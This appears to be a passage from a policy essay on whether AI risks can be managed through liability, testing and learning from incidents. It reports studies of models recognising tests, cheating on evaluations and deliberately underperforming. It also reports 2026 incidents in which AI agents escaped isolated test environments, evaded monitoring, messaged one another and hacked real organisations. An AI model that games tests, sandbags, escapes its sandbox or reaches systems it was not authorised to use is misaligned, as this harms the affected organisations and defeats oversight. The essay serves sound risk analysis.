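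The point at which liability stops working depends on how much the firm is worth and on the price of safety measures. A firm worth $500 billion would keep buying at least one measure until the cost of a disaster reached $2.5 trillion. If each measure cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, even the $50 billion firm would buy two measures against Risk B, although nine would be worth buying. A legislator needs these figures to judge whether liability can handle a particular AI risk, and classing the risk as different in kind doesn't provide them.

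Human extinction is a stricter boundary, because there would be no court and nobody to sue. But this would hardly change the firm's behaviour, since it already expects to pay for only 0.5 percent of the harm from Risk B, which people would survive. Weil's punitive damages could still make the firm more careful about either disaster if smaller failures with the same causes came first.

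## Testing when failures are rare or the system can recognise a test

An official deciding whether to license an AI system, or an insurer deciding whether to cover it, wants to know how dangerous it is before it does any harm. The usual way to find out is to test it. Bourgon doubted such tests because AI models increasingly recognise them, but tests can also mislead even when a model doesn't recognise them.

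A test can support the claim that a product rarely fails if four conditions hold. The product has to run in conditions like those of real use, and for long enough that failures have a good chance of appearing. Any failures during the test have to be tolerable, and the product has to behave as it would if nobody were testing it. A kettle manufacturer can easily meet all four by boiling a few hundred kettles thousands of times each with ordinary tap water. The worst result is a few burnt-out kettles, and a kettle works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen.

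### How long a test has to last

Suppose a system fails r times a year on average, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n years without failing is about e^(−rn). A tester who wants to rule out rates above r with 95 percent confidence has to run it for long enough that a system with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

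A system-year is one system running for one year. Ruling out a failure rate above Risk A's takes 3 system-years without a failure, while ruling out a rate above Risk B's takes 3 million.

Running many copies at once saves time but doesn't make the test less dangerous. Over 3/r system-years, a system that fails at rate r will fail three times on average. Those failures would cost $30 million for A and $30 trillion for B. Even without a failure, testing B would cost $3 trillion at $1 million per system-year, and the risk being tested has an expected harm of $10 million a year.

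Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

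Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. They calculate that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion. Engineers who can test for only 1,000 hours but want to claim a million must already more or less believe the claim before they start testing.

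Fixing the faults that a test reveals helps less and less over time, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system. AI developers who retrain a model after a bad test result have the same problem.

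Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. AI developers have some of this advantage because they can run many simulated conversations with a model in a short time. If a company runs a million of them without a failure, that rules out a failure rate above about three in a million. But if the public then has a billion conversations a year with the model, there could still be 3,000 failures a year. Ruling out more than one failure a year, as in Risk A, would take 3 billion test conversations, which is expensive but imaginable, while Risk B would take 3 million billion.

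### Design analysis in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they knew that testing could not demonstrate this for software. Littlewood and Strigini write that the certification guidelines for civil aircraft therefore set no numerical limit for software errors and instead ask for good engineering practice and documentation. They thought this fell far short of the assurance such systems need.

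British nuclear guidelines never allowed safety analysts to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater safety also had to have separate protection.

Two protections that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million if their failures are independent, but often they aren't. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than there would be if the failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. A company that uses one AI model to monitor another should expect a similar problem, especially if both models were trained on the same data.

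Some engineers think testing can do more. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international standard for safety-related electronics highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding grade of system, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

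The sample-size limit applies beyond AI, and regulators who met it in aircraft asked for other kinds of evidence. Such evidence may be harder to get for AI. Littlewood and Strigini say confidence in a design comes from simplicity, small changes to a trusted predecessor, and a well-understood theory of how the product behaves. Aircraft engineers can read the program they are certifying, but a large language model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can yet read its parameters in the same way. If both testing and design analysis are weak for advanced AI, there is good reason to expect less from safety certification, and an analyst can account for this in the expected-loss formula by lowering the estimate of how much harm certification prevents.

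### Tests that don't resemble use

Epic, an American hospital software company, sold a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the model seemed highly accurate in the company's internal validation, but that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In old records, a prescription showed that a doctor already suspected the disease, but a doctor who needs a warning hasn't prescribed the antibiotics yet.

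Testing the model on more of the same records would not have helped. The 3/r rule works only if test cases resemble real ones. Otherwise, a larger sample just gives a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. Missed sepsis is serious for the patient, but cases are common enough for hospitals to notice that a model is failing, so this risk is closer to Risk A than to Risk B.

General-purpose systems are harder to test realistically because developers can't foresee every use. The Knight Institute cites "Sydney", an early version of the Bing chatbot, which behaved strangely in long conversations that its developers evidently hadn't expected. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* dismisses the sepsis model as a relic of the 2010s and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. The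 paper's argument is about how fast AI spreads, but the study also bears on testing, because Epic knew that hospitals would use its model to look for sepsis, while ChatGPT has no single use to test for.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports an early measurement, made with OpenAI. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to break rules secretly, then tested them on 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions, such as lying or sabotage, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

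The researchers also counted how often the models mentioned a test in the reasoning they write before answering. This rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. It rose much more, from 2.0 to 20.6 percent, during a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only at improving capabilities. Further experiments on o3 showed that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely, so some of the apparent improvement may not carry over to real use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* gives the same warning. Mentions of a test rose by only 2.2 percentage points for o3, too little to account for most of a 12.6-point fall in covert actions, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

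Later figures suggest that this happens often. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, so counting only those would have suggested that awareness was falling.

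Looking inside the models is a possible solution, but it isn't reliable yet. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models with publicly available parameters all distinguish internally between a test and real use. But a tester can't rely on that general distinction to determine whether a model recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a mark in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. They then used the marks to check several methods of reading a model's internal activity, and none reliably identified the runs in which the model had recognised a test.

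In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the published report on how it tested the model, Anthropic scored transcripts of automated audits from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema complains that the card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

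### Which way the error runs

OpenAI researchers found that models behaved worse in a test, which they often recognised, than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real uses. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

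The difference seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is about. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the match between test cases and real ones was approximate. Still, a developer who assumed that tests always overstate how well models behave in real use would have adjusted these results in the wrong direction.

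Other experiments tell a model that it is being tested or monitored and measure how its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports results from one test environment that offered a dishonest shortcut. Telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which it took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a similar experiment by researchers in India on ten mostly older models. The models followed rules more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite work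 on open-weight models in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates

A test result can also depend heavily on how people score it. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test instead of solving the task, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

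| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

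Newer models may cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI, found a cheating rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. It gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but peralice found a rate of about 30 percent for the same model on a different benchmark. Because the two figures for Opus 5.5 differ so much, legislators should be wary of any single figure for how often a model cheats.

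A low rate of misbehaviour can also be hard to interpret. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to hide it. This resembles the "self-sealing" reasoning AgentMa complains about, but METR avoids the problem by saying what other evidence would help. It wants developers to monitor their own use of the models, give outsiders deeper access to internal systems than a normal pre-release evaluation allows, and avoid training models to make their written reasoning look good.

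### What tests can still establish

METR still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

Testing is still useful when a model can recognise a test, because a model that completes a task without cheating has the ability either way. A test can therefore set a lower bound on what the model can do. Setting an upper bound is harder, because a model might fail through poor tools or deliberately underperform, as some did in Apollo Research's evaluations. But if a system can't carry out the steps that lead to a disaster, its behaviour when nobody is testing it matters much less. METR thinks current models' limited capability is a more important barrier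 to a catastrophic loss of control than their intentions, but expects intentions to matter more as models improve.

Capability tests can form part of a safety case, in which a developer states its claims about a system's safety and gives evidence for each step of the argument. The National Academies recommended that software engineers make such claims explicit, along with their assumptions about the environment. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks the skills to cause a particular disaster, that monitoring would catch an attempt, and that the computers running the model can't reach critical systems. The safety case can then hold even if one test is weak, provided the other steps don't depend on that test.

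Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that such claims are rarely certain, so experts also have to say how confident they are. For Risk B, the remaining doubt can be decisive. Suppose reviewers are 99 percent sure that a safety case is sound, and think the yearly chance of disaster would be one in 10,000 if it were unsound. The doubt alone adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year, which is as large as Risk B itself.

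Current system cards don't always make their claims explicit. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the company's second threshold for biological danger, but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have crossed it. If developers named that result before testing, outsiders could check the decision.

### How much test recognition matters

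Suppose an analyst learns nothing from the tests a model recognises, and that the others are as informative as real use. If q is the share of tests the model recognises, only 1 − q of them count, so the test has to last

n ≈ 3 ÷ (r × (1 − q))

system-years. The table uses some of the measured rates, though the studies counted awareness in different ways, and adds two more extreme cases.

| Share of tests recognised | Test needed for Risk A | Test needed for Risk B |
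|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3 system-years | 3 million system-years |
| 45.5 percent (Opus 4.6, when asked) | 5.5 | 5.5 million |
| 83.7 percent (highest rate in OpenAI's study) | 18 | 18 million |
| 99.9 percent | 3,000 | 3 billion |
| 100 percent | no test is long enough | no test is long enough |

Even the highest measured rate of test recognition makes the test only about six times as long, while going from A to B makes it a million times as long. At these rates, the disaster's rarity is a much bigger obstacle than test recognition. Recognition would make testing impossible only if a model recognised every test.

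The calculation is probably too optimistic. Testers can't reliably tell which runs to discard, and the tests a model fails to recognise may be mild situations that reveal little about how it behaves in dangerous ones. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure a situation was real would also pass any test it merely suspected was one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Declining was reasonable because nobody can estimate the error this introduces.

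Restaurants, too, clean their kitchens when they expect a health inspector, so inspectors come unannounced. AI developers can similarly compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This works if failures in real use are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. For Risk A, test recognition is therefore another source of error that developers can estimate and correct. They can't make the comparison for Risk B, because a failure in real use would be the disaster itself. But they couldn't have established Risk B's failure rate by testing even if the system never recognised a test.

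A government can account for this without calling AI different in kind. Suppose compulsory testing costs $3 million a year and would prevent 40 percent of the harm from Risk A. The expected loss is then $9 million a year, compared with $10 million for doing nothing. If test recognition halves the share of harm prevented, the expected loss rises to $11 million, and testing is worse than doing nothing. Licensing also becomes less effective if officials rely on the same tests, so Bourgon's warning weakens the case for two of the policies he recommended to US senators in 2023.

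## Learning from incidents when the first large failure may be the last

When tests miss a fault, engineers usually discover it after something goes wrong. Commercial aviation owes much of its safety to such discoveries. After a crash, investigators look for the causes and recommend changes. Regulators make airlines and manufacturers apply them across the fleet, and fewer aircraft later crash for the same reason.

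The cycle fails if engineers correct the wrong thing. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers corrected every fault they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Another Comet broke up in April. Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly varied the pressure inside it, as flights would, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand metal fatigue.

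Aviation can learn from crashes because its failures recur, so fixing the cause of one crash can prevent later ones. A crash may kill everyone aboard, but the industry and society survive and can learn from it. Investigators can usually trace the causes from wreckage and flight recorders. The lessons also apply to larger failures, since a design fault that brings down an aircraft with 40 passengers could bring down one with 400.

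### What the first incident can teach

Suppose that investigating the first incident cuts the later rate by 90 percent. Without learning, Risk A would strike ten times in ten years on average and cost $100 million. With learning, the first strike still comes after about a year and costs $10 million, but the remaining nine years add only 0.9 strikes on average, or $9 million. The expected total is about $19 million.

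Risk B also has an expected cost of $100 million over ten years, but learning from its first strike saves money only if B would otherwise strike again within that time. The chance of two strikes in ten years is about one in 20 billion. Learning therefore reduces the expected cost by about $450, or less than 0.001 percent.

In general, if people would expect m incidents over the period without learning, and the first incident cuts the later rate by a fraction f, then

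share of expected harm removed = f × (1 − (1 − e^(−m)) ÷ m)

Every risk in the table has an expected cost of $100 million over ten years before any learning, and f is 90 percent throughout.

| Average time between incidents | Cost of one incident | Expected saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Risk A) | $10 million | $81 million |
| 10 years | $100 million | $33 million |
| 100 years | $1 billion | $4.4 million |
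| 1,000 years | $10 billion | $450,000 |
| 1 million years (Risk B) | $10 trillion | $450 |

The saving shrinks steadily as incidents become rarer, and most of it is gone when they occur once a century. Waiting for the first incident before acting is therefore a reasonable choice for A but a terrible one for B. A government can work this out from how often each kind of incident occurs, without putting B in a separate category.

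### Bostrom and Wildavsky on trial and error

Bostrom likewise thinks people cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error. Such risks are also recent, so neither evolution nor culture has prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have to foresee these threats and pay to prevent them, rather than wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it.

Bostrom's argument rests on the fact that extinction leaves no survivors to learn. The calculation for Risk B gives a similar result for a disaster that nearly everyone survives. The survivors might learn a great deal from losing $10 trillion, but the next such loss would be a million years away on average, so what they learned would barely reduce the expected cost.

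In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error against people who wanted to keep new technologies out of use until somebody had solved the problems they might cause. He thought taking risks makes life safer because people find out about dangers while they are still small. Refusing to try anything new is also dangerous, because it leaves existing hazards in place. A hospital that rejected every new anaesthetic until someone proved it harmless would go on losing patients to the old one.

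Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident, he wrote that mistakes happen and that risk is part of life.

But he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought that learning to recover from errors was usually the better strategy. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that people would need to anticipate difficulties from which they "could not recover" if they saw their situation as so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe.

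So Bostrom and Wildavsky disagree less about a disaster like B than about how often such cases arise. Neither position settles what to do when a rare disaster shares its causes with small, frequent failures. People could then learn about the disaster from the small failures without suffering it, and in 2026 many AI companies and legislators hoped they were doing this.

### The breach of Hugging Face

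In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on a computer. These agents were taking a test of hacking skill in what should have been an isolated environment and were looking for ways to pass it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach mainly to an unreleased research model. Agents running the model found flaws in a shared software service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. The test the agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in those messages. The agents tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. Many already had the answers they needed but kept going because they had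 read that the scoring also checked how they found them, which was not true of OpenAI's version of the test.

Training may have encouraged this. During one run, agents increasingly probed and got around the limits of their tools, and some earned rewards for it. OpenAI also ran the test without the monitors it used on much of its other work. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

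An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using the message board, and other agents reaching the internet, in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. After the agents' activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. As with the Comet, engineers had fixed what they suspected was wrong and put the system back to work before they understood the failure.

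Aviation authorities usually give crash investigations to a body independent of the airline. OpenAI commissioned two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside those dates, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of why nobody acted on them.

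OpenAI's changes were more thorough the second time. It restricted internet access, began building stronger isolation, and required monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

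### Similar failures at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures in its own records, and it found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. It also describes a fourth failure, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Correcting the misconfiguration would have prevented the first three failures but not the fourth, so the model's behaviour needed correcting too.

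A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that the earliest case happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. The letter also quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, which recognised that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its environment were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Mythos 5 did real harm while treating a real environment as a test, whereas testers usually worry about a model recognising that it is being tested.

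Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that resembles the incidents, a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Nolan (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that it moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that in September the company found another case of unauthorised access. Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

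One company's failure therefore prompted corrections at another, just as a crash at one airline prompts corrections at others. But an airline knows when one of its own aircraft has crashed, whereas an AI company may learn of its own failure only after a rival announces one.

### Whether the repairs worked

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the network restrictions again and reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* shows that the new monitoring partly worked. It raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then found similar cases, some of which had triggered less severe alerts than they should have. When an agent hadn't found the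 information it was looking for, staff had sometimes assumed that it hadn't got out.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. The model involved will not return to training. OpenAI added two independent controls, either of which should block the route the agent used.

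Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said the exercise had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Wildavsky recommended this kind of trial and error, in which people look for failures where they would do little harm.

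It didn't find every weakness. METR and Redwood said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found others, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

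In the learning cycle, repairs should make failures rarer, but nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether they have. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) described six newly disclosed incidents in mid-September. About a week later, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported dozens, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. These numbers rose partly because OpenAI was searching its old records. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents escape 40 times in one quarter and 20 in the next, while the share that a company notices rises from 25 to 75 percent. Known escapes would rise from 10 to 15 even though actual escapes had halved.

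News of a failure can also be slow to reach the people it affects. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. The Australian government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

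In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the allegations are unproven and that 80 incidents would not mean 80 successful attacks. In the same month OpenAI named four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, that will have access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the evaluators can report freely, the count of incidents should become easier to trust.

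### Precursors or a different type of event

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", which would make it a precursor of something much larger. A catastrophic loss of control would probably share several of its causes: agents getting past technical barriers, doing things nobody told them to do, and sharing what they learned, while staff misread the alerts.

Other features of the breach suggest the opposite. The agents were looking for test answers, and OpenAI had switched off most of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. The agents also interfered with one another, and some refused to take part after recognising that the others were hacking. Staff were able to end the runs when they decided to.

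A catastrophe would presumably require agents that keep their access after people try to remove it, and the published accounts of 2026 give little evidence about how likely that is. The incidents therefore seem to be precursors of one part of a larger disaster, the failure to notice and contain an agent. We can learn much less from them about what a more capable agent would do after it escaped.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far the lessons from a precursor apply to the large failure. Suppose Risk B has a precursor once a year on average, and investigating the first one leads to repairs that cut the rate of both the precursors and B by 90 percent. Ignoring harm from the precursors themselves, the expected cost of B over ten years falls from $100 million to $19 million, as it did for A. If the same repairs prevent 90 percent of later precursors but only 10 percent of the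 risk of B, the cost falls only to $91 million. In both cases the public sees small incidents almost stop, but in the second, most of the risk of B remains and few precursors are left to warn of it.

Suppose a law requiring companies to report and investigate incidents costs $1 million a year. The law is worthwhile for Risk A, where it saves $81 million over ten years for $10 million. For a Risk B without precursors, almost all the money is wasted. For a Risk B with yearly precursors, the law pays for itself if the lessons remove more than about 11 percent of the risk. Bostrom's objection to learning by trial and error therefore applies fully only to disasters that come without warning, or whose warnings teach people almost nothing about them. Weil's punitive damages for near misses depend on the same link between small failures and large ones.

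### How nuclear analysts use near misses

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often very rare reactor accidents happen. In accident-precursor analysis, they take an actual event and calculate how likely it was to end in serious damage to the reactor core, given which protections had failed and which were still working.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average. In one of every 1,000 such losses, all its backup generators fail to start, and in one of every ten of those cases, the operators fail to restore cooling in time. Each loss of power then has a one-in-10,000 chance of damaging the core, so the plant's yearly chance of core damage from this cause is 5 in a million.

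A hundred plants running for 20 years would probably have no such accident, but they would lose power about 100 times, and engineers can test generators as often as they like. The analysts can therefore estimate each step from observed events. If inspectors find that one plant had a broken generator when its power failed, the analysts might raise the chance that this power loss would lead to an accident to, say, one in 200. Adding up the chances for all 100 power losses and dividing by 2,000 years of operation gives about 7.5 accidents in a million years, 50% more than the estimate without the broken generator. The analysts must avoid counting the broken generator twice, because the original one-in-1,000 figure may already allow for such faults.

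The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979. It generally counts an event as a precursor if the event carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in 1,000.

Three Mile Island shows why somebody has to do this work. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made a similar mistake and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the core melted. The industry could have learned from the less serious incident at Davis-Besse, but nobody had made sure that the lesson reached the people who needed it. OpenAI's security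 team was in much the same position in early July, when it responded to the outage without knowing the significance of what another team had seen in May.

### What precursor analysis would need for AI

To use this method, analysts would have to agree on the steps between an escaped agent and a catastrophe. Engineers know how a reactor core melts, but people who study AI disagree about how an AI system could cause a disaster, and whether it could. Analysts could still draw up a partial sequence, in which an agent leaves its restricted environment, staff fail to notice, the agent obtains lasting access to other computers, and people cannot shut it down. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how often the early steps happen, but not of how often people would be unable to shut an agent down.

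The estimate of yearly risk can depend almost entirely on the missing figure, the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe. Suppose agents escape 80 times a year. If that chance is one in 10 million, the yearly risk is 8 in a million. If it is one in 10,000, the yearly risk is 8 in 1,000, a thousand times as high. Counting incidents more accurately would do little to narrow this range.

Analysts would also need to know whether the remaining protections fail independently. At OpenAI, agents that broke into internal systems could read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios, these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that has got past one barrier may find it easier to disable the next.

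Past incidents, like insurers' past claims, are a limited guide to future risk, because a new model may be better at escaping or have different reasons for trying. OpenAI warns, "Future incidents may not resemble this one."

Companies do not yet publish anything close to such an estimate. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, before the company had found its own breaches. Because the rating is a word, not a number, an outsider can't calculate how much those breaches should have changed it.

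A risk analysis could be useful even without reliable numbers. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on rare accidents in well-tested systems, recommends paying several times more attention to doing the analysis than to the figures it produces. An analyst who had to write down what would stop an escaped agent after an alert would have noticed that OpenAI relied on a person to end the run. On 20 September that step took more than two hours, and automatic shutdown is now a stated goal of the company.

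## Restriction or resilience in the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology

Nobody can yet say how likely an escaped agent is to cause a catastrophe, but governments still have to decide how to prepare for one. They can try nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a dangerous capability, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing the most capable models. Or they can build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by paying hospitals to repair their software.

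Two computer scientists who call AI a normal technology made the best-known argument for resilience, and some of their critics call AI abnormal and want restrictions. If these preferences depend on the label, people who class AI differently should want different policies, and they should rarely change their policy views without also changing how they class AI. The two camps have argued in public since 2025, so their arguments provide some evidence on both predictions.

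### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future and will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They recommend governing AI without drastic intervention and making resilience the main defence against catastrophe.

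They call the prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median is a poor guide to rare disasters. The river town in the earlier example has no flood in its median year, but its expected flood losses are $2.5 million a year. So even a correct prediction about the median wouldn't justify the prescription by itself.

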